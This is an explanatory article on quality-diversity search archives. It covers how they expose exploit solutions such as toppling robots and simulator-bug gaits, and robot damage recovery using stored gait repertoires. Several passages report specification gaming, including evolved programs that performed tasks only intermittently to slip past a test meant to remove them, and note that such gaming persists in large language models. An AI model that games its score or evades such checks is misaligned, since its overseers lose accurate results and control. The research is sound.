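# Quality-diversity archives as a way to expose exploit solutions and to route around them

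## What a quality-diversity archive stores and what counts as an exploit

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms search for many different solutions, each good compared with others of its kind. They come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which a program improves designs by copying them with random changes and keeping the better copies. An ordinary optimizer set to design a fast robot returns the fastest one it found, while a QD algorithm returns an archive, a stored collection that might hold the fastest robot found at each of many weights. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive...* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) lists applications as varied as soft robots, images that fool neural networks, 3D-printable objects and walking robots that recover from damage.

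Automated search maximizes the score its designer wrote down, which seldom captures everything the designer wanted. An exploit is a solution that scores well without doing what the designer intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Many involve exploits, such as simulated creatures that scored for speed by falling over, or a program-repair tool that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list. A QD archive can hold an exploit alongside solutions that do what the designer intended but that a plain optimizer would have discarded. Someone looking through the archive can then spot the exploit and use one of the other solutions instead. However, an archive can also fill entirely with exploits.

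### Score, descriptor, niche and elite

To run a QD search, a designer supplies two measurements. The score, or fitness, is a number $f(x)$ for each candidate solution $x$, such as the distance a robot covers in ten seconds. The descriptor $b(x)$ is a short list of features in which the designer wants variety, such as a robot's height and weight. A higher score is always better, but no descriptor value is better than another. The evaluator, which produces these numbers, may be a simulator, a program, a learned model or a person.

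The possible descriptor values form a feature space, which the designer cuts into regions called niches or cells. With $d$ features and $n_i$ intervals along feature $i$, the number of niches is

$$k = \prod_{i=1}^{d} n_i .$$

Two features with five intervals each give 25 niches, and six such features give 15,625. Vassiliades and colleagues noted that people had used grid archives only with two to six features, and this growth explains why. Their variant fixes the number of regions, $k$, in advance and spreads them evenly through the space, however many features it has.

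Solutions compete only within their niche, where the one with the highest recorded score is the elite. The archive stores whatever score the evaluator produced, even if it is wrong.

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) used this arrangement to evolve soft robots in a simulator. Each robot occupied a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each block was either empty or made of one of four materials: stiff bone, soft tissue, or one of two muscles that contract in opposite phase. The score was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds. Earlier evolutionary runs on the same task had rarely used bone, despite many attempts to encourage it, and a bonus for bone might have produced far too much of it. So Mouret and Clune made the percentage of bone one feature and the percentage of the cube filled the other, with 128 intervals each. They could then search for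 the fastest robot in each of the 16,384 niches without deciding beforehand how much bone was right.

### How MAP-Elites fills the archive

That experiment used MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. *DEI* (2026), a paper on evolving programs that fight each other for control of a simulated computer's memory, still calls it the canonical quality-diversity algorithm. MAP-Elites works as follows.

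1. Generate a batch of random solutions, evaluate each one, and put it in the niche that matches its descriptor. Where several land in the same niche, keep the highest scorer.
2. Pick one occupied niche at random, with equal chances for all, and copy its elite.
3. Mutate the copy, or combine it with parts of another elite.
4. Evaluate the result $x'$ to obtain its score $f(x')$ and its descriptor $b(x')$.
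5. Find the niche $c$ into which $b(x')$ falls.
6. If the niche is empty, store $x'$ there. If it has an occupant, replace the occupant only if $x'$ scores higher, and discard the loser.
7. Return to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

If $A(c)$ stands for the solution that the archive holds in niche $c$, the update rule is

$$A(c) \leftarrow \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } A(c) \text{ is empty or } f(x') > f(A(c)),\\ A(c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

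If a new solution ties with the incumbent, the incumbent stays. An empty niche accepts any solution, however badly it performs. Step 2 ignores scores when choosing parents, so weak elites are chosen as often as strong ones. In the basic version, each solution is evaluated only once and keeps that score until a higher-scoring solution replaces it. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that later algorithms mostly keep this structure and change how they produce new candidates. Some replace random mutation with gradients or with strategies that adapt the direction and size of their steps.

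Spreading the search over thousands of niches can lower the quality of the solution found in each one. In Mouret and Clune's soft-robot experiment, ordinary evolutionary algorithms filled far less of the map than MAP-Elites but did better in the niches they reached, measured against the best robot that any run had found for the same niche. The best robot overall did not differ significantly between the methods. In a second experiment, with small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm over 20 runs, even at finding the single best network. The elites' ancestors often came from distant parts of the map, which suggests that mediocre solutions of one kind served as stepping stones to good solutions of another. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary, and the soft-robot experiment had only eight runs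 for MAP-Elites and seven and five for the rivals.

### Coverage and the QD-score

Researchers usually summarize an archive with two numbers. Coverage is the fraction of niches that hold a solution:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of occupied niches}}{k}.$$

Some niches may be impossible to fill, since physics may allow no robot of a given height and weight. Mouret and Clune therefore divided the number of filled niches by the number that at least one run of any algorithm had filled, which gives a higher figure than dividing by $k$. The fraction of niches filled can be low. *Loreley* (2026), a system that evolves entire code repositories, ended its run on the software library markdown-it with 18 of 128 niches occupied, or 14.1%. Its other runs ended between 14.8% and 17.2%, but they used different grids, so the percentages can't be used to rank the tasks.

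The QD-score adds up the scores of all elites:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{c\ \text{occupied}} f(A(c)).$$

An empty niche contributes zero, so the formula assumes that scores are never negative. The sum grows when the search fills another niche or improves an elite. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties*, a 2026 paper on searching for new optical materials, uses the sum because it reflects both spread and quality in one figure.

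A maze experiment in *Quality Diversity* (2016), the article that set out the field's common framework, shows that an archive can have full coverage and still have a low QD-score. Simulated robots had to reach a goal point, with a top score of 1,000. The descriptor recorded which of four compass directions a robot mostly faced during each fifth of its trial, which makes $4^5 = 1{,}024$ niches and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs on the easiest maze ended between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three ended at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although every niche was full. Many of the robots in those three archives were useless because they had only driven around inside a dead end, facing north, east, south and west in all the required orders.

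The QD-score revealed the problem here because the bad robots had low scores. It would not reveal an exploit with a high score, because an exploit adds as much to the sum as a legitimate solution with the same recorded score.

Both measures also depend on the features and grid that the designer picked. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which searches for ways to fool models that grade step-by-step reasoning, restricts its coverage figure to the 25 niches of its grid for this reason. Vassiliades and colleagues dropped coverage and QD-score for a test closer to what a user of an archive wants to know. They blocked passages in a maze, or removed a leg from a simulated robot, and then counted how many stored solutions still worked.

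### The forerunner, and how QD differs from other kinds of search

Before MAP-Elites there was novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, devised for virtual creatures. Evolution in such worlds tended to settle on one body plan per run, whichever was easiest to make move. Lehman and Stanley responded by giving each creature two separate goals. The novelty goal rewarded it for having an unusual body:

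$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ creatures most similar to $x$ in height, mass and number of active joints, taken from the current population and from a store of past ones. (This $k$ counts neighbours, not niches; they set it to 15.) The competition goal was the number of those 15 neighbours that $x$ outperformed at travelling. A tall, thin creature thus had to beat other tall, thin creatures and never met the fast, squat ones.

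They compared this with three alternatives, in 15 runs each. Rewarding novelty and global fitness together produced the single best traveller, but local competition made the fullest use of the various body types. A typical run with local competition maintained a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and several quadrupeds at once. Rewarding fitness but not novelty left the population clustered around one design. MAP-Elites later achieved much the same result as local competition more simply, because it replaces the shifting set of neighbours with a fixed grid and compares each new solution with only one existing solution.

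In a passing remark that bears directly on exploits, Lehman and Stanley argued that the strategy that wins overall in an artificial world may be a side effect of the world's design. For example, one physics engine might favour four legs and another might favour worms. If so, the overall winner partly reflects the engine, and a search that returns only the winner passes that side effect on to its user.

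Other kinds of search also return more than one solution. Multimodal optimization looks for several peaks of the score and ignores any type of solution that has no peak of its own. Multi-objective optimization takes two or more scores, such as speed and cost, and returns only the trade-off front, which is the set of solutions that no other solution matches or beats on every score. QD keeps a solution that is worse than another in every respect anyone cares about, as long as it is the best of its type. The soft robots included quick, flexible ones like rabbits and slow ones with a heavy bony back like turtles, and QD kept both. The distinction between QD and multi-objective optimization is less firm in mathematics than in practice, since *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recasts QD as a case of multi-objective optimization.

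### What counts as an exploit, and where one can enter

An exploit is a solution that scores well through a flaw in the score, descriptor, simulator or test and does not do what the designer wanted. AI safety researchers use a near-synonym, "specification gaming". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its leading example, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down. This required no intention to cheat, since flipping the block was easier to find than stacking it and the reward was the same for both.

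Exploits can enter a QD search through five openings, and it is worth keeping them apart because each needs a different repair.

The score is the most familiar source of exploits. In 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault. The simulated physics was sound and the creatures did move, but the score didn't distinguish walking from falling. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before the measurement began.

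A flaw in the descriptor instead puts a solution in the wrong niche of the archive. Suppose the descriptor of a four-legged robot records which feet touch the ground, but the contact sensor misses light touches. A gait that drags one foot gently will then count as three-legged. Its speed may be measured accurately. It would lose to the good four-legged gaits, but it is compared with three-legged gaits and beats them. Anyone who later needs a gait for a robot with a broken leg will select this one and find that it needs all four legs. Ordinary optimization can't have this fault because it has no niches.

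Many exploits come from simulators. One program for simulating soft robots saved computing time by taking larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. The steps were then so long that a creature's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the program detected the collision and pushed them out with force. Each push added energy, which let the creatures vibrate across the ground. The experimenters had asked for locomotion, so these creatures scored correctly under the simulator's physics, but they would lie still on a real floor.

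When the recorded score is the true score plus random noise, a mediocre solution will sometimes score highly by luck. MAP-Elites then keeps that score, and a better solution that scores only its true average cannot replace it. The lucky solution did nothing to cause its high score, so "exploit" may seem an odd word for it, but selection can also favour solutions that use chance to pass a test. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, and tested each new mutant in isolation. Programs soon evolved that performed their speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster afterwards.

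That leaves the constraints nobody wrote down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that outperformed the best previously known designs by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

The openings partly overlap. When physicists asked an evolutionary algorithm for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point in space. One can call this either a fault in their energy model or a missing constraint. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the 2018 collection, with 26 newer cases from across machine learning. It likewise separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, and describes its categories as somewhat overlapping. Its cases also show that the problem persists in large language models.

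### Four niches, one exploit

In an invented example, a designer wants walking robots and scores each one by how far its centre of mass moves in a two-second trial. The archive's only feature is body height, divided into four niches. After some time, the archive looks like this.

| Niche (body height) | Elite | Its height | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.5 m | crawler on short legs | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
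| 0.5 to 1 m | trotting quadruped | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 1 to 2 m | striding biped | 1.6 m | 0.9 m |
| 2 to 3 m | stiff tower that topples forward | 2.8 m | 1.4 m |

The tower repeats Sims's exploit. When it falls flat, its centre of mass moves about half its height, or 1.4 metres, which is farther than any of the walkers travels.

A single-optimum search would return only the tower. A multi-objective search for robots that are both fast and short would return the tower, the quadruped and the crawler, but not the biped, because the quadruped is both faster and shorter. MAP-Elites returns all four, so the designer can discard the tower and start work with the quadruped immediately. With an ordinary optimizer, the designer would have to fix the score and run the search again, which might then exploit another loophole. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes this cycle in the testing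 of an ice-hockey video game, where standard reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) settled on a few high-reward tricks and developers had to fix one before they could find others.

The archive can still lose a legitimate solution to an exploit in the same niche. Suppose that the biped's mutated offspring include a stiff robot, 2.4 metres tall, which topples and scores 1.2. It enters the empty top niche, and a taller descendant that scores 1.4 replaces it. Later, the search produces a 2.3-metre robot that really walks and covers 0.8 metres. The algorithm discards it because 0.8 is less than 1.4. The three legitimate elites in the other niches survive because the exploit never competes with them. Coverage is 100% either way, but the QD-score is higher with the exploit (4.0) than it would be with the walker (3.4).

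The good outcome also depended on the choice of feature. Toppling scores well only for tall bodies, so a descriptor based on height confines it to one niche. If the designer had asked for robots in four colours instead, a tower could have won every niche, because colour doesn't affect whether a robot can topple.

The algorithm doesn't mark the tower as an exploit. The archive stores a solution, a score and a descriptor for each niche, and by those data the tower is the best result of the four. Its position in the archive may hint that it is an exploit. In the soft-robot maps, Mouret and Clune noticed a long, narrow island of high scores where robots filled about 7% of the cube. These robots were upright sheets one block thick, and some quirk of the simulator let them outrun thicker bodies. Mouret and Clune thought a conventional optimizer might need hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal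 that region, whereas it was visible at a glance on the map.

But a real discovery would also look like an isolated patch of high scores. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. They concede that no objective test separates the two kinds of surprise, so someone has to inspect the solution. The roboticist Peter Krčah evolved virtual creatures to jump, and scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some appeared to improve on earlier jumps nearly tenfold. When viewed on screen, they turned out to be heavy heads on long poles, which fell over head first and swung their feet into the air.

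## A walking robot's archive of gaits and recovery from damage

In the toppling tower example, the designer needed the other elites because the highest scorer was an exploit. A robot that loses a leg also needs alternatives, because the gait (the pattern of leg movements) that used to be fastest may now barely move it. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a QD archive for this purpose in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, published in *Nature* in 2015. The archive also contained a gait that the team had thought impossible.

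Robots at the time usually handled damage by diagnosing the fault with sensors and then switching to a plan that engineers had written for it. This failed whenever the diagnosis was wrong or nobody had written the right plan. Cully and colleagues' method, Intelligent Trial and Error, needs no diagnosis. Before the robot goes into service, MAP-Elites builds a repertoire, which is an archive of controllers for one robot, each producing a different behaviour. After an accident, the robot tries a few of them, measures how fast it moves with each, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

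### Building the repertoire

The robot had six legs with three motors each. Its controller swung every joint back and forth once a second. Six numbers for each leg, 36 in all, set how far the joints moved, when in the cycle they moved, and how long they stayed in the higher position. Each number could take 21 values, so there were $21^{36}$, or about $4 \times 10^{47}$, possible controllers.

The score was the distance the robot covered in a set direction in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time that each foot spent on the ground:

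$$b(x) = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_1(t),\ \dots,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_6(t)\right),$$

where $C_i(t)$ is 1 if foot $i$ touches the ground at time step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each share fell into one of five levels (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), so the grid had 15,625 niches.

MAP-Elites started from 400 random controllers and ran for 40 million simulated evaluations. Each time it copied an elite, each of the 36 numbers had a 5% chance of changing. The finished repertoire held about 13,000 gaits. One run took two weeks on a 16-core computer, and the team made eight repertoires independently. They could hardly have done this on the real robot, since 40 million five-second trials would amount to 6.3 years of walking, as Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*.

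After 20 million evaluations, MAP-Elites had filled about 83% of the niches, compared with 55% for random sampling. Its gaits were also faster, averaging 0.22 metres per second against 0.06.

### The niche that should have stayed empty

One of the 15,625 niches was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet ever touches the ground. The team expected it to stay empty because they assumed the robot couldn't walk without putting a foot down, but MAP-Elites filled it. According to Lehman and colleagues, the puzzled researchers watched a video of the solution and saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, with its feet in the air.

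Whether this gait is an exploit depends on what the descriptor was for. Both recorded numbers were accurate, since the simulated robot moved forward and its feet stayed off the ground while the simulator was counting. (The simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure the settled gait and not the starting position, so it didn't record the flip.) But foot contact was a stand-in for how much the robot uses each leg. Read that way, six zeros mean that the robot uses no legs, which is false because the elbow-walker pushes itself along with the upper parts of its legs. Someone looking for a gait that could survive the loss of a whole leg might turn to this niche first and be misled.

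Lehman and colleagues classed the elbow-walker as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, but they classed a very similar case as a bug. In that experiment, MAP-Elites controlled a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible, and the experimenters had disabled the gripper so that the arm could only push. The search found ways to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers open and lodged between them, after which the arm could carry it. Both solutions satisfied the score and descriptor, but only the arm's solution did something the experimenters had tried to prevent.

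The elbow-walking gait can be called an exploit, but it could also be the right gait for a robot whose feet have all broken off.

On the physical robot, the gait would probably have recorded no speed, because the camera that measured speed sat on top of the body and the measuring software gave nonsense readings when the robot flipped over. The gait is best described as a useful discovery that also revealed a weakness in the descriptor.

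A search for the fastest gait might not have revealed the elbow-walker, because it would have had to be faster than every upright gait, and the best of those reached about 0.40 m/s in simulation. In the archive, it competed only with other gaits that kept all feet off the ground. The team also had a reason to look at it, because they had firmly expected that niche to stay empty. Anyone who builds an archive can do the same deliberately by listing the niches that should be impossible to fill and inspecting any solutions that appear in them.

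### How the damaged robot chooses what to try

The simulated speeds in the repertoire come from an intact robot, so once the robot is damaged they are only guesses. Cully and colleagues correct them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that takes a few measurements and estimates a quantity everywhere else, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Here it estimates the simulation's error, which is the measured speed minus the simulated speed. The model assumes that two gaits have similar errors if the robot's feet touch the ground for similar shares of the time in both.

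The search, called map-based Bayesian optimization, runs as follows.

1. Take the simulated speed of every stored gait as its predicted speed, and treat all the predictions as equally uncertain.
2. Pick the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. Run that gait on the damaged robot for five seconds and measure its speed.
4. Correct the prediction for that gait, and correct the predictions for similar gaits by a smaller amount.
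5. Stop if the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the highest current prediction, or if the robot has made 20 trials. Otherwise return to step 2.

The robot then walks with the fastest gait that it has measured.

Let $m(x)$ be the simulated speed of gait $x$, and suppose that the robot has tried gaits $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and measured speeds $y_1, \dots, y_t$. The corrected prediction for any gait is

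$$\mu_t(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}).$$

The last bracket lists the $t$ errors $y_i - m(x_i)$. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the correlations between $x$ and each gait tried so far, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the correlations among the tried gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Multiplying by $\mathbf{K}^{-1}$ prevents two nearly identical trials from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. The uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$ starts at 1 and shrinks near the gaits that the robot has tried:

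$$\sigma_t^2(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} \mathbf{k}.$$

The rule for choosing the next gait, known as the upper confidence bound, is

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \left[\mu_t(x) + \kappa\,\sigma_t(x)\right],$$

and the search stops when

$$\max_i y_i \ \ge\ 0.9\, \max_x \mu_t(x).$$

For the walking robot, Cully and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.05. A larger value would make the robot try gaits with uncertain performance more often. They kept $\kappa$ low because MAP-Elites had already done most of the exploring in simulation.

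In an invented example with three gaits, gait A has the highest simulated speed, 0.30 m/s, so the robot tries it first. Gait A reaches only 0.05 m/s, which is 0.25 m/s below its prediction. Gait B has a correlation of 0.6 with A, so its predicted speed falls by $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ m/s. Gait C is uncorrelated with A, so its prediction stays the same.

| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | Correlation with A | Prediction after the trial | Uncertainty bonus | Sum |
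|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The search continues because 0.05 m/s is below 90% of the highest prediction ($0.9 \times 0.24 = 0.216$). The robot tries C next, although C was the slowest of the three in simulation. If C measures 0.22 m/s, its speed becomes both the best measurement and the highest prediction, so the search ends after two trials.

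With the settings used for the real robot, two descriptors have a correlation of 0.6 when they are about 0.35 apart, for example when one leg spends 35 percentage points more of its time on the ground. One trial noticeably changed the predictions for about 10% of the repertoire. If each trial had affected more of the repertoire, the search would have been faster, but it could have ruled out good gaits along with bad ones.

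### Results on the physical robot

Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions, running each of the eight repertoires five times per condition, for a total of 240 runs. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot always stands on three legs while it moves the other three forward.

| Condition | Median speed after adaptation (m/s) | 5th to 95th percentile | Hand-designed gait (m/s) |
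|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.12 |

After adapting to a missing leg, the robot walked nearly as fast as an intact robot using the hand-designed gait. Across the four damaged conditions, adaptation took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds, and 95% of runs finished within 16 trials and 134 seconds. The undamaged robot needed 3 trials and the repaired one 3.5. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials.

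The team replaced parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They ran these tests in simulation because tests on the real robot would have taken months and broken it repeatedly. They removed each of the six legs in turn and ran each variant 480 times.

| Variant | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
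| Bayesian optimization in the repertoire, ignoring simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient (small step-by-step improvements) in the repertoire | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimization over the 36 numbers, no repertoire | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient over the 36 numbers, no repertoire | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit came from the repertoire. Random picks from it reached about 80% of the full method's speed after 17 trials, while neither method without a repertoire found a working gait after 150. Almost every gait in the repertoire is good for its kind, so a robot that tries a few will probably find one that doesn't depend on the missing leg. The Gaussian process helped only when it started from the simulated speeds. Without them, 17 trials were too few to learn which regions of a six-dimensional space were worth testing.

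### Why the trials also expose simulator errors

The update rule uses the size of an error but not its cause. In the example, the prediction for gait A drops to 0.05 whether the gait fell short because the robot had lost a leg or because a flaw in the simulated physics had made it look fast. A single real trial would be enough to demote a gait like that of the vibrating soft robots. In this setting, a simulator exploit delays the robot by a few seconds but doesn't end its mission.

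The results for the undamaged robot suggest that this correction was needed regularly. If the gait with the highest simulated speed had walked as fast as predicted, the search would have stopped after one trial. The median was three trials and the 5th percentile was two. The reality gap, the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the real robot, was therefore large enough to rule out the simulator's first choice in nearly every run.

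A replication with a different six-legged robot found a wider gap between simulation and reality. Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021), in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, had set the friction of the simulated floor high to discourage gaits that drag the feet. The search then produced gaits that relied on this grip and slipped on the laboratory carpet. The robot needed 9 to 12 trials to settle on a gait even when undamaged. With one or two legs disabled, it still ended up walking twice as fast as the hand-designed gait, although there were only six physical experiments. Transferability models, which learn to predict which simulated controllers will work in reality, address the same gap during the search instead of afterwards.

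Trial and error corrects only part of the repertoire. In the example, gait B lost more than half its predicted speed without being tried. If A was an exploit and B a legitimate gait with similar foot contacts, the search lowered B's prediction because of an error that applied only to A. Other exploits, far from any gait the robot tried, keep their high predictions after the search stops, and the robot may try them first the next time it is damaged.

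The correction also relies on accurate measurement. When the damaged robot flipped over, the camera software sometimes reported that it had travelled several metres forward. Such a reading would have made the fall appear to be the best gait and ended the search. Cully and colleagues therefore set every distance below zero or above two metres to zero. Two metres in five seconds is 0.4 m/s, about the speed of the fastest gait in simulation, so higher readings were implausible.

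### Where recovery fails

The robot can only choose among the behaviours it has stored. Cully and colleagues showed this with a second robot, an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. They broke its joints in 14 ways and made 15 runs for each. In 12 of the conditions every run succeeded, usually within 10 trials. In the other two, only 60% and 80% of the runs succeeded, because the archive did not contain the postures that would have worked.

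The team blamed the descriptor, which recorded only the gripper's final position. An arm with eight joints can reach most points in many ways, but each niche kept only the posture that spread the bending most evenly over the joints. If damage made that posture impossible, the repertoire contained no alternative for the same point. The arm could only try postures meant for other points, one of which might bring the gripper to the bin because of the damage.

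The choice of descriptor mattered much less for the walking robot. Cully and colleagues tried ten others in simulation, including body tilt and the energy each leg used, and the median speed after 17 trials stayed within 17% of the original. Even six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave 0.232 m/s, compared with 0.241 m/s for foot contact. The choice probably mattered less because nearly all of these features vary with how the robot moves, so a grid over any six of them will separate gaits that use the legs differently. The arm's descriptor, by contrast, recorded only the outcome.

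Trials also take time, about eight seconds each for the walking robot, and a gait that fails may make it fall. A fall is tolerable in a laboratory but might not be on a staircase or next to a person. The repertoire offers some protection, since the arm's repertoire contained only postures in which it didn't hit itself. But MAP-Elites had tested those postures on an intact arm, and they may not be safe for an arm with a joint stuck at 45 degrees.

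### Later repertoires

The original method finds one good way to walk forward. A robot that has to get somewhere must also turn and back up, so later work built repertoires of these movements. In Reset-free Trial and Error (2018), each niche holds a movement that takes the robot to a different place after a few seconds. A planner strings these movements together, and a Gaussian process learns from every step how the damage distorts them. Allard and colleagues pointed out that the repertoire holds only one way of making each movement, so if that way needs the missing leg, the robot can no longer make the movement properly.

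Their own system, Hierarchical Trial and Error, stores movements in layers. The top layer holds three-second movements, each of which combines three shorter ones from the layer below. The robot can carry out the shorter ones with different sets of legs, so it can keep the same movement while changing the legs that produce it. Allard and colleagues removed the right middle leg of a real six-legged robot and had it cross a maze, with 16 runs per method. Their system needed a median of 26 actions. Reset-free Trial and Error needed 53 with a repertoire based only on the final position, partly because the robot could no longer turn left well. It needed 46 with a repertoire that also recorded which legs touched the ground, but planning with so many stored movements made this version take by far the most time of any method.

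More niches do not always help. Mailer and colleagues compared repertoires with 20,000 and 40,000 niches, built with the same amount of computation. The smaller repertoires led to faster walking in three of four patterns of leg failure, because the search had more evaluations per niche. The larger ones needed fewer trials in the hardest pattern, in which two neighbouring legs failed. *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to five types of controller and to sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 niches, all in simulation. Repertoires with 10,000 niches produced the fastest gaits after damage.

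Another way to avoid simulator exploits is to train without a simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a real four-legged robot learn its repertoire in five hours of practice. Their system, URSA, also derived its own descriptor from the robot's joint angles and body height. After damage, the robot searched the repertoire with the method of Cully and colleagues. URSA beat both of the learning methods it was compared with in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and 3 of 5 real ones, though the real tests had only two runs each. It did worse when whole legs failed. One neural network produced all of its gaits, and many of them relied on the same limbs, so damage to one limb could impair a large part of the repertoire.

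Learning in the real world avoided the simulator's flaws, but the score was still flawed. URSA's reward for moving forward did not penalize sideways drift and turning enough, so the robot learned gaits that veered off a straight line. Its designers also allowed only upright postures into the repertoire, to protect the robot from falls. Mailer and colleagues similarly gave a speed of zero to any gait in which the body touched the ground. Either rule would probably have prevented the search from discovering the elbow-walker. Safety limits set before a search can exclude solutions that no one anticipated.

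A gait can also do well in a five-second trial and deteriorate soon afterwards. To account for this, Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, ran candidate gaits in simulation for much longer beforehand and recorded how their quality changed. After damage, a simulated six-legged robot tried gaits for 0.75 seconds at a time and was never put back in its starting position. The selection rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas Cully and colleagues add a bonus, so Kim's rule ranks gaits that are likely to be decent above gaits that might be excellent.

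Kim compared the system with a simplified version of Intelligent Trial and Error on 108 tasks. The system's final gait scored 0.106 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The share of runs that ended with a very poor gait was 27.8 percentage points lower. In tests on a smaller set of tasks, removing the penalty for uncertainty made the final gaits worse. Those tests were inconclusive about whether it helped to rank gaits by their long-run quality, which had been the original idea. The results are relevant to choosing among stored gaits but provide little evidence about archives, because all 24 candidates were variations on one good gait for an intact robot.

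Kim's experiments also measured how much performance the robot lost while searching for a new gait. When the damage was a locked joint, the old gait still worked fairly well. Adaptation found a better final gait, but average quality over the whole episode, including the trials, was slightly lower than if the robot had kept using the old one. The difference was within the margin of error.

Some recent work does not use a repertoire. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that needs no prior training and searches for a new gait after the damage, using a model of the robot's own body. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a soft robot with a new body and a failed actuator has only nine trials and no stored behaviours. Its results give a baseline for judging whether prior knowledge, such as a repertoire that took two weeks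 to compute, improves recovery enough to be worth having.

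## Screening out controllers that work only in the simulator

Cully and colleagues' damaged robot ruled out simulator exploits by trying them. Researchers have also built screens that act earlier, during the search or before a controller reaches a robot. The transferability approach runs a few controllers on the real robot and learns from them where the simulator is reliable. Domain randomization, which needs no robot, repeats each simulation with slightly different physics and favours solutions that still work.

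### Why a search favours simulator errors

Suppose that a simulator gives controller $x$ the score

$$f_{\text{sim}}(x) = f_{\text{real}}(x) + e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the simulator's error. The search has access only to the sum, so a large positive error helps a controller as much as real speed does. Even if the errors average zero over all controllers, the winner's error will usually be positive, because a controller that the simulator underrates is less likely to win. In an archive, this selection happens separately in every niche. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of current methods, warn that controllers can excel in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases".

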